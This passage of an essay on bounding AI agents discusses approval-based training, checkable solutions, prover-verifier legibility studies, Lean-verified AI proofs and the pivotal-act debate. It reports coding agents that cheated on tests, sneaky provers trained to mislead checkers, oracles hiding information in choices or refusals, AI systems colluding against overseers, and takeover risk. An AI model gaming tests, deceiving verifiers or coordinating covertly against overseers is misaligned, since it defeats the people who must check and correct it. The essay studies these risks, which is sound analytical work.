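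Ngo doubted the safety benefit because approval and reward are mathematically interchangeable. Any fixed set of approval scores can be converted into rewards by subtracting the discount factor γ times the highest approval available at the next step from each step's approval. An ordinary agent with these rewards has the same best strategy as a short-sighted agent with the original approval scores. For example, if γ is 1 and the approvals along the best path are 10, 8 and 5, the rewards are 2, 3 and 5, which add up to the first step's approval of 10. An agent trained on accurate long-term forecasts may therefore learn to make long-term plans of its own.

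He also thought an overseer could fall for a manipulation before it happened. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book, and the imagined propaganda may persuade the overseer. An overseer who can't imagine later steps in that much detail would be safe from this, but couldn't train an agent to build a rocket, because which bolts to make today depends on details of the design months from now.

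Defenders of approval replied that people make different mistakes with the two methods. A small error in a reward can make a disaster the highest-scoring outcome, which an ordinary agent will search for, while a small error in approval is more likely to let through a poor step. In the boat race *CoastRunners*, an agent kept circling a lagoon, and nobody watching would have approved of it continuing. Ngo answered that an overseer who notices such behaviour can penalise it in ordinary training too.

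MONA does better in the later experiments, which concern behaviour that the overseer does not notice. The same rules scored both coding agents, but only the one that learned from later rewards cheated. Ngo's formula implies that some ordinary reward would also have produced honest tests, but the developers would have had to find it. The experiments do not show whether an overseer can guide an agent through a task as long as designing a rocket.

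The objection that the overseer will reject good plans is harder to answer. Farquhar and colleagues rely on plans being easier to judge than to make, but how much easier varies between tasks. Move 37 in Go was not much easier to judge than to find, since experts who could see the whole board still misjudged it. Defenders suggest strengthening the overseer, for example with AI systems that argue for and against each step. The agent could also explain its step before the overseer rates it, so that the overseer approves some good plans it would otherwise reject. But Farquhar and colleagues note that this can make single-step hacking more likely, because the agent then earns approval for persuasive explanations even when the step is bad.

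## Accepting surprising solutions that can be checked

An overseer who approves each step in advance has to forecast where it will lead, and will sometimes reject a good step because its merit is hard to see. Some tasks need no forecast because anyone can test the finished solution. The principal can then let the agent search in any way and restrict only which solutions to accept. This argument, the reply from checking, denies premise 3, the claim that a tight bound permits only what its author predicted.

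Suppose a principal wants two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. Trying each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) takes 23 divisions to reach the first factor, 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. This gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. For the product of two 300-digit primes, trying each prime in turn would take roughly 10²⁹⁷ divisions, while a computer can multiply the two primes in well under a second. Better factoring methods are much faster than trying each prime, but still slower than multiplication.

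Multiplying the factors tests the answer equally well however the agent found them. The principal doesn't have to predict the answer or understand the method, just as a principal who sets a minimum quality in delegated search doesn't have to think of the options.

### How often checking is easier than finding

A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and in P if a computer can quickly find one. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. If P and NP were the same, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short formal proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity.

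The reply that solutions can be checked doesn't depend on the answer to this question. It only requires that the principal can easily check solutions but can't easily find them alone.

How easy a solution is to check also depends on what the agent claims about it. A principal can confirm that a delivery route is shorter than 900 km by adding up the distances. Confirming that no shorter route exists is usually much harder, because there may be no short proof to check. A principal who relies on checking can therefore often be sure that a solution is good enough, but not that it is the best.

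### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, call the system that gives a solution the prover and the less capable system that checks it the verifier. A good check has two properties:

- **Completeness:** the verifier accepts correct solutions from an honest prover.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects incorrect solutions, even from a prover that is trying to fool it.

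Kirchner and colleagues also count a wrong answer from the prover as a failure of completeness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) treats correctness separately, because a system can fail at some problems and still give checkable solutions to others.

A verifier is complete if it accepts every good solution and sound if it rejects every bad one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, by accepting everything or rejecting everything. For factoring, multiplying the proposed factors gives a check that is both complete and sound. Less perfect checks may reject good solutions or accept bad ones.

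The free agent in the introduction's invented example gains 100 or, with probability *p*, loses 1,000. If *p* is 10%, its expected value is −10, much worse than the confined agent's 39. Suppose the principal adds a check that accepts 95% of good plans and 5% of bad ones, and that a rejected plan yields 0. The free agent's expected value then rises to 80.5 (0.9 × 0.95 × 100 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000).

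This assumes that the agent doesn't try to get bad plans past the check. If it can reword a bad plan 50 times, and the check has an independent 5% chance of missing the problem each time, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and the expected value falls to about −7. A low average error rate is not enough against such an agent, which is why the definition of soundness includes provers that try to deceive.

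### Tasks without an exact test

The main objection to the reply is that most important decisions have no test like multiplication. Suppose a retailer asks an agent for a plan to open 20 shops in a new country. An accountant can check the plan's arithmetic and a lawyer can check the leases, but the only way to check whether customers will come is to open a shop. A pension reform is even harder to check, because its effects take decades to appear and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Kirchner and colleagues accept that neither people nor AI models can be perfectly complete or sound in informal domains.

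The retailer could open one shop first, which would risk about a twentieth of the money. But like any gradual start, this would reveal only the problems that appear on a small scale.

The retailer could also check the parts of the plan that can be tested and use judgement for the rest. The danger is reward hacking. If the test is whether first-year sales reach a target, the agent might propose discounts so large that the shops can never make a profit.

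A third option is to train the agent to give solutions that are easier to check. This can help a checker who can judge a solution but is short of time or skill, though it doesn't create an exact test where none exists.

### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied legibility, which is how easily a less capable checker can tell a correct solution from a wrong one. They used school mathematics problems with known answers. Both the prover and the smaller verifier were language models from the GPT-4 family.

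Training the prover only to get the right answer made it very accurate, but also made its solutions harder for people with limited time to judge. The solutions looked very different from those people write.

To make solutions more legible, the researchers repeated two steps:

1. They trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from provers of earlier rounds.
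2. They trained the prover to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earned the most for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned the most for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.

The sneaky role forces the verifier to become more robust, so the helpful role has to meet a stricter standard. Kirchner and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of this game, where the verifier commits to its standard first, a stable outcome exists exactly when the check is complete and sound. In the proof, a prover can be any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions, so the result doesn't guarantee that training real language models will reach such an outcome.

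In the experiment, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, even though the only verifier in training was a small model. This is encouraging for principals who can't have people check everything. However, the same training made the sneaky prover better at misleading people, who became worse at spotting the errors in its solutions.

The more legible model was also less accurate. Kim and Lee report 60% accuracy for the model trained to be checkable and 80% for the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax" and found that it shrank somewhat in later rounds.

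Whether it is worth giving up accuracy for legibility depends on how harmful errors are and how many of them the check catches. Suppose acting on a correct answer is worth 1 and acting on a wrong one is worth −*k*. A principal who acts on every answer from the more accurate model gets 0.8 − 0.2*k* on average. A principal who uses the more legible model and rejects all its wrong answers gets 0.6, which is better if *k* is more than 1. But if the check misses half of the wrong answers, the legible model is worse at any *k*. It makes twice as many errors, so the principal still acts on as many wrong answers as with the accurate model, and gets fewer correct ones.

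### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. They first trained a solver only to get correct answers. Then they kept the solver fixed and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The translator earned reward for keeping the solver's answer and for convincing the verifier when that answer was correct. A sneaky translator, which knew the correct answer, tried to argue for a different one.

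| Study | Trained only for correctness | Trained jointly for correctness and checkability | With a separate translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | about 80% | about 60% | – |
| Kim and Lee | 57.0% | 22.3% | 56.9% |

The test had 1,024 problems, so the difference between 57.0% and 56.9% is about one problem. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time.

This shows that the method preserves accuracy, but a translator that copied the solver's text word for word would do that too. Making solutions easier to check is harder, and Kim and Lee did not test with people whether the translations achieved this. They observed only that the translations became shorter and more structured during training.

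The 22.3% probably also exaggerates the tax. Kim and Lee suggest that the jointly trained model may have done badly partly because it had to write its proof without reasoning first. Their solver and translator were based on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and the verifier was smaller, so the figures may not hold for current models.

Both studies also needed an answer key during training, which nobody has for an unsolved problem. Every school problem has a solution that a person can follow, so there is always one for a translator to produce. But a superhuman agent's solution may have no short explanation that its principal could understand.

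Mathematicians already divide the work in a similar way. *Reading Messy Proofs* (Fortnow, 2026) discusses complaints that OpenAI's AI-generated papers are badly written. Fortnow finds that Claude may be worse than OpenAI's unreleased model at proving theorems but is better at writing up the proofs. He adds that first versions of human proofs are often hard to read, and that he gave up on fully understanding some famous ones.

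### Proofs that Lean can check

Formal verification, which Claude used on software libraries, also works for mathematical theorems. Many mathematicians now write formal proofs in Lean, a language with its own proof checker. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that code was correct, as Fortnow recounts in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

Human checking is less reliable than machine checking. László Babai's fast method for deciding whether two networks are the same had been public for 14 months when Harald Helfgott found a serious error, which Babai then repaired. A proof that Lean has checked can't contain this kind of faulty step unless the checking program has a bug.

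On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems, some with Lean proofs. Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026) that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have tried more than 3,700 and failed to solve over 90% of them.

A low success rate matters little if a computer can reject the failures. If each of the roughly 3,300 failures had instead produced a plausible but wrong proof, and a mathematician had needed a week to find each error, finding them all would have taken more than 60 years of work.

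Writing a proof in Lean used to be so laborious that large projects needed teams of volunteers. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes an argument that requires *n*ᵏ/2ⁿ to be less than 1. This fails for some small values of *n* (2, 3 and 4 if *k* is 2), which a mathematician can ignore on paper but has to handle separately in Lean. It is even harder to prove formally that a computer can do certain simple operations quickly, which is so obvious that Fortnow had not mentioned it in his account of the proof. But AI is reducing the work involved. After he drafted the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a result he had used to illustrate the difficulty.

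Some mathematicians already use Lean to decide what to release. Tristan Buckmaster released three results related to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, after Lean verified the results. He held back a fourth because its verification had not finished.

People still have to check that the theorem in the Lean file is the one they wanted. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) compares Lean to a calculator, which does arithmetic correctly but can't detect whether someone typed in the right sum. If a file defined a "large" problem as one with at most ten variables, Lean would accept a proof that a slow method solves every large problem quickly. But reading the statement is much less work than reading the proof, and Anthropic keeps its statement files short for this reason.

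### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

One of the most surprising results that Lean has checked concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. Given a list of conditions, each about three on-off switches, the task is to find out whether some setting of all the switches meets every condition. Checking a proposed setting is easy, since it only means going through the list. But *n* switches have 2ⁿ possible settings, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 switches.

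In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that, for some number *c* greater than zero, every method for solving 3-SAT with *n* switches needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. This is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). If they are right, a better method might make *c* smaller, but each extra switch would still multiply the time by a fixed factor.

OpenAI and Anthropic both released refutations on October 26, 2026. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input, writing 14 million tokens (words or parts of words). OpenAI's model found its own method on the same day.

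In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives the new running time. Apart from a much smaller factor, it is 2 to the power of a constant times

*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*).

The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no fixed *c* can work. But it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.66 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰ and still about 0.13 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

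This is the strongest kind of case for accepting surprising solutions that can be checked, because Lean could verify the proof without anyone having predicted or understood it. Experts had not expected such a result. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove assumptions of this kind in the near future, though he thought no one could be completely confident in them. A principal who allowed only approaches that experts found promising might well have excluded this one.

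People began to understand the results only afterwards. The website that hosts Anthropic's paper labels it only partly understood by humans, and OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within two days of the release. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported an even simpler one.

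OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time than its paper does, but still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Stefan Szeider confirms that the Lean file correctly states the intended result for this slower time.

### What a correct result can lead to

A proof checker establishes that a result is correct, but a principal might want to know other things before accepting it. Anthropic counts more than 800 papers that assume the ETH or a stronger hypothesis. Many of them show that some other problem is hard if the hypothesis is true. For example, the obvious method for finding *k* people in a group of *n* who all know each other takes about *n*ᵏ steps, and the ETH implied that no method could do much better.

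These papers contain no errors, because they prove only what follows if the hypothesis is true, but now that it has been refuted, they no longer support their conclusions. Fortnow stresses that the conclusions may still be true and that the new method does not speed up every hard problem. It offers nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, for instance. The refutation was unwelcome mainly to people who had relied on the hypothesis. One of them is Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch, whose new book on hard problems Fortnow calls badly timed.

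Some correct results can do much more damage. In a joint statement on cryptography (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which the US government has designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

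The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Even so, the news had effects that a proof checker could not have revealed. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

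An attack on a cipher is easy to check by testing whether it recovers the secret message. This makes cryptography an ideal task for an agent that can search freely but whose results are strictly tested. But the better an attack does on that test, the more dangerous it is. An AI that could output only proofs would pose the same problem if one of its proofs showed how to break a widely used cipher and someone published it.

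### What the principals could have foreseen

Whoever set the problem of proving or refuting the ETH could not have predicted the method, and few would have predicted the answer. But they could have listed the main consequences of each possible answer. A proof would strengthen the results that assumed the hypothesis, and a refutation would remove their support. Because papers state their assumptions, the problem-setter could even have listed the ones affected. In this sense, a principal could foresee much of what would follow from a solution they did not anticipate.

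It would have been much harder to foresee whether the new method would be practical. Someone who wants to find a secret key can often rewrite the search as a 3-SAT problem, so a method that quickly solved large 3-SAT problems in practice could break many codes. OpenAI's method can't do this. Szeider calculated that it tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a problem that large.

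The result matters mainly to theorists, but Lean would also have accepted a proof of a practical method, which could have exposed private messages and bank transfers. Szeider published his calculation the day after OpenAI released its paper, which did not state the number. After checking that a proof is correct, a cautious principal would do such a calculation to check its consequences before publishing.

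The companies that tested their models on cryptography had a better idea of what might happen. Anthropic and OpenAI say they run these tests to learn what models can do before releasing them and to give defenders time to act. The companies knew that if a model found a weakness, the result would be a possible attack, so they could have decided beforehand who would see the results, even without knowing whether any weaknesses existed or how serious they would be.

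Both companies had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. This change suggests that the findings came earlier, or were more serious, than the companies had expected.

A principal can thus separate accepting a result as correct from deciding what to do with it. The agent searches freely, a program rejects the failures, and a small group of people studies the successes before anyone publishes or uses them. If fewer than one attempt in ten succeeds, the group reviews far less than if it had to approve every idea in advance. The reviewers may still fail to recognise a dangerous use, especially if the result is new to them.

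Keeping a result secret also prevents outside researchers from finding simpler proofs or practical defences. Secrecy protects people only until somebody else makes the same discovery, which may not take long. The two companies' models refuted the ETH on the same day, and each company independently found weaknesses in cryptography.

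## Whether the highest-stakes tasks can be done by foreseeable means

Like secrecy, tight bounds protect people only from the developer that adopts them, not from a competitor whose agents have none. Supporters of premise 2 can therefore concede that most of an agent's value comes from foreseeable work. They can still argue, more narrowly, that a few tasks matter more than all the others, above all preventing a catastrophe from someone else's AI, and that people may be unable to think of or check the plans that would achieve this.

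### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky made this case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. An AI is *unaligned* if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A *pivotal act* is a task large enough to prevent other people from building an unaligned AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's example is burning every GPU, the type of chip that most AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this, but he thinks a pivotal act would have to be almost as powerful.

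His argument has four steps:

1. About two years after one developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, perhaps five others will be able to.
2. A safe but weak AI does not stop them. A sponge is very safe too, Yudkowsky remarks.
3. People cannot perform a pivotal act now, so an AI that performs one must use facts about the world that people don't know.
4. People who lack those facts cannot work out everything the plan would do, so they cannot check it.

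He concludes that if a plan is powerful enough to save the world, people can't ensure it is safe to use just by checking it. He would accept an AI that completed such a task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so he isn't asking for near-certainty.

Steps 3 and 4 are open to doubt. People may be unable to do something, such as repairing every known type of security flaw in the world's software, because it takes too much labour and not because they lack a fact. They can also learn a new fact from an agent and test it separately before they approve a plan that relies on it. Yudkowsky answers that a deceptive agent chooses what to show them, and that a plan's effects depend on a world nobody fully understands. In cases of strong cognitive uncontainability, people might not recognise a working plan even after seeing all of it.

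### The oracle that only proves theorems

Yudkowsky also wrote a dialogue about making a powerful AI safe by restricting what it can output. Alice wants to build an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. Bob keeps finding ways it could still do harm, so Alice keeps adding restrictions.

| Restriction | What people can still get from the AI | Bob's objection |
|---|---|---|
| It only answers questions | Advice and designs of any kind | It may come to want something other than answering questions |
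| It sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon, inside three layers of simulation, and nobody tells it about humans | Advice and designs, over one radio link | It could learn a lot from its own code and manipulate whoever reads its answers |
| It sends only a few bits, at a fixed time | A choice between two policies | Its choice could steer the world towards a hostile AI |
| It only proves theorems chosen in advance. A program checks each proof and reports yes or no, and then thermite destroys the checker | One bit, which confirms that a theorem is provable | The system might really be safe, but it is now useless |

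Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable. Bob asks how the answer would save the world. He grants that such an oracle could put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but thinks it would have advanced MIRI's own safety research by a month at most. Most of that research is working out which theorems to prove. If the oracle could also suggest theorems, it would again have many ways to influence what people build.

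The open problem of a *relevant limited AI* is to find a restricted system and a task that avoid this outcome. Agreeing to build only theorem-proving oracles wouldn't solve it, because some developers would break the agreement.

### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changed

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, says where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had produced with Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the code proved the right statement, and several proof checkers had accepted it.

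Alice's oracle would have contributed much less than this. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that mathematicians had widely assumed for decades that the Riemann Hypothesis was true. A bare "yes" would have confirmed the many results that depend on it but surprised almost nobody. Mathematicians mainly hope to find new ideas in the proof, which the oracle would have discarded. So far they have extracted few. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

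The proof does not prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI, so Bob's objection holds for his own example. But the objection is much weaker for software, where programmers often know exactly which theorem they want proved, as in Claude's work on software libraries. A one-bit answer is enough to tell someone whether a program is safe to install. The oracle could not repair a faulty program, and checking one library would not be pivotal, but thousands of such answers would make the world's computers harder for a hostile AI to break into.

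The Riemann proof was also evidence about AI itself. Williams reports that Yudkowsky said people had named this theorem in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI." Williams adds that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. The proof is also poor evidence of what a sealed oracle could do, because Alpöge had guided Claude for months.

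The dialogue assumes that the AI cannot trick the proof checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's main checker and in others. Breitner responded by building a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, and the Lean community used it on the Riemann proof. He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to.

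### Getting more out of the oracle

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* proposes a way to get whole designs from a sealed AI without letting it choose between them. If a million lock designs meet the specification, an AI that can pick any of them could hide about 20 bits of information in its choice. Asking for the shortest valid design, with ties broken alphabetically, leaves only one correct answer.

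The AI also has to convince a simple checker that no shorter design exists. It can do this through an *interactive proof*, in which the checker asks random questions that the AI cannot foresee. If each round exposes a false claim half the time, a false claim has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving 40 rounds. People can then obtain a 1,000-bit design with about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a valid design begins with a given string.

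This method works only for problems that people can state mathematically. The proposal rates software and hardware design as clearly possible but probably not pivotal. It rates nanotechnology, meaning machines built from individual molecules, as clearly pivotal, but leaves open whether anyone could write the specification. A design that met a faulty specification could still be dangerous.

The AI could also refuse to answer. If it is able to answer 20 questions, it can choose among about a million patterns of answers and refusals, and so influence what people ask next. The proposal calls this a potentially fatal problem. People could commit beforehand to a full plan of what to ask after each answer or refusal, but then they would already need a strategy for saving the world. The AI would only supply the missing technical steps, so the overall plan would again be foreseeable.

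### Many ordinary contributions

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He agrees with Yudkowsky that AI could permanently take power from humanity, but he thinks many smaller contributions can reduce the danger without any one of them being decisive. Aligned AI systems could speed up safety research and convincingly demonstrate the risks. They could also use up opportunities, such as easy profits, that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

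Whether small contributions add up depends on what kind they are. Suppose ten groups can each build a dangerous AI, and each has an independent 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 97%. Stopping eight of the ten groups reduces it only to 51%. But if all ten adopt safety methods that cut each group's risk to 1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to about 10%. Christiano's view is therefore strongest for research that every developer can use, and it depends on careless developers using that research too.

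Defenders of Yudkowsky's view reply that attackers may have the advantage. If an unaligned AI can kill everyone even when equally capable aligned systems oppose it, good safety research by most developers is not enough. They add that an AI that speeds up safety research will probably speed up the development of dangerous AI. Christiano answers that defences can improve along with threats, as they do against terrorism, and that AI could help negotiate and enforce agreements between developers.

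Christiano also objects to pivotal acts on political grounds. A company powerful enough to destroy everyone else's chips could dictate whatever else it liked, so governments would see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks ordinary political influence is more likely to achieve the same restrictions.

Christiano's alternative relies heavily on speed and scale. He wants AI to run factories, write software and help make policy, and describes a good outcome as "like humans but faster". Relying on speed and scale doesn't necessarily favour tight bounds, however. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* notes that he wants aligned systems to be competitive with unaligned ones, while MIRI is more willing to settle for very narrow abilities. A bound that made agents much slower or less capable would fail his test of competitiveness, even if it made them more predictable.

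### Powerful systems for bounded tasks

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can get superhuman work from many separate AI services, each of which does a bounded task with limited time and resources. A translation service, for example, may need to know a lot about the world, but its only task is to translate the text. For larger projects, some systems could propose plans, others could criticise them, and people could choose which plan further systems carry out. Drexler thinks a society with such services could build strong defences before anyone creates a dangerous agent.

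Dividing a project among separate AI services would let people use solutions they hadn't anticipated without giving one agent control over the whole project. A materials service could suggest an alloy that nobody had thought of, and a separate service could test it. But the people in charge would still have to foresee what the services would do together.

Yudkowsky doubts that developers can keep abilities separate. He argues that the best methods for solving a wanted problem also solve unwanted ones, just as a system that can drive red cars can drive blue ones. He also expects sufficiently advanced systems to cooperate against their overseers. If one AI designs a machine and another checks it, the designer could promise the checker a share of the gains from approving a harmful design. Drexler replies that people can make such deals difficult by training the systems differently and limiting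 their communication. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheats from a shared record, which supports limiting communication, although those agents had not made any deal.

### Whether people can check the plans

Nate Soares of MIRI asks what would make someone at least 50% confident that an AI was about to perform a pivotal act safely. That confidence could come from checking the plan, understanding how the AI arrived at it, or having watched the AI succeed at many similar tasks. He thinks people understand too little about how AI systems reason, and he knows of no pivotal act with harmless versions to practise on.

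Soares has two objections to checking the plan. First, the plan might contain long strands of DNA that supposedly code for a protein factory, which builds tiny machines. People would find it hard to confirm that the strands do this and nothing else. Second, a real plan branches, because later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Ten experiments with three possible results each can turn out in 59,049 ways. People cannot review every branch in advance, so they have to trust how the AI will respond.

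They could review the plan in stages, looking only at the branch they have reached. This avoids the second objection but takes longer, and it does not help with the DNA.

Some of Soares's readers replied that people don't need to be able to check every plan if they can identify the kinds that are hard to fake and accept only those. One reader's example was a textbook on how to align AI, which a group of experts could study for months. Another suggested plans written in ordinary language for people to carry out, with other AI systems auditing each part. People could test the auditors on plans written by humans, and replace words in the AI's plans with synonyms to destroy hidden messages.

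Critics answered that a superhuman author might write a convincing fake, and that people can be wrong about which kinds of work they are good at checking. Kirchner and colleagues lend this worry some support, since their training also produced a model that was better at misleading human judges. But those judges had limited time, so the result doesn't show how a group of experts would do after several months. Christiano thinks checking is much easier than inventing in virtually every field of research, which is clearly true of formal proofs but much less clear for DNA that does something new.

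In spring 2026, a reviewer on the forum LessWrong rejected the claim in *AGI Ruin* that people can fully understand only an AI weaker than themselves. He wrote that AI models were already much better than he was at finding security flaws, yet he could have understood everything they did if they had explained it. The models were useful largely because they worked faster and did not get tired. By November, mathematicians had a proof from Claude that none of them yet understood, though computers could check it. The reviewer's example also depends on the AI explaining itself honestly, whereas Yudkowsky is concerned with one that doesn't.

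### How much time there is

Yudkowsky expected AI to improve suddenly, so that many safety problems would appear at once and people would have only one chance to solve them. Christiano expected AI systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback and combine these abilities in large projects. He thought they would be useful for safety research before they became catastrophically dangerous. The 2026 reviewer judged that events had favoured Christiano, because developers had trained models in much the way he described and progress had been gradual.

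Readers of the review objected that gradual progress can still have sudden effects, just as a river that rises by a centimetre a day does no damage until it overflows its banks. They also disagreed about whether AI was helping with the right kind of research. One cited automated safety studies with strong results, while others replied that models were still poor at the conceptual work needed to align a superintelligence.

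Even if Christiano was right about the order of events, the useful period could be short. In a November 2026 interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year at roughly 10%, and significantly higher if developers proceeded at full speed. Patel reports that Christiano gives no single current method better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and hopes AI systems will find a solution as they improve.

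Six months of research at ten times the normal speed would equal five years of ordinary work. That could be enough if the problem needs many small improvements, but perhaps not if it needs an experiment that takes a year. Recent forecasts have also underestimated the pace of progress. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

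### Whether coordination is possible

If governments can stop everyone from building dangerous AI, nobody needs a superhuman plan to do it. Officials could count chips, inspect data centres and punish violations, all of which people can describe in advance. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that an agreement among the most powerful developers would only delay the danger unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

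MIRI's *The Problem* later put more weight on politics. It puts the chance of human extinction above 90% without an aggressive response from governments, but says such a response could avert the catastrophe. MIRI still holds that developers cannot predict a superintelligence's strategies. It proposes that people use a foreseeable strategy of their own and not build the superintelligence.

The 2026 reviewer thought governments could prevent the development of such AI for well over two years if they were serious, because developing it depends on the cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people. A defender of Yudkowsky's essay replied that this would only be a delay. If better methods halved the required computing power each year, a project that needed 100,000 chips today would need about 100 in ten years and be much harder for inspectors to detect.

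Christiano wants the leading companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Otherwise, he argues, they could not safely slow down later even if they saw their models going wrong, because China could steal the technology and continue.

A delay also makes it easier to check plans. Suppose experts need a year to study a design for a defence against hostile AI, but a competitor is six months from building such an AI. The experts would have to approve the design before they finished studying it, or do without it.
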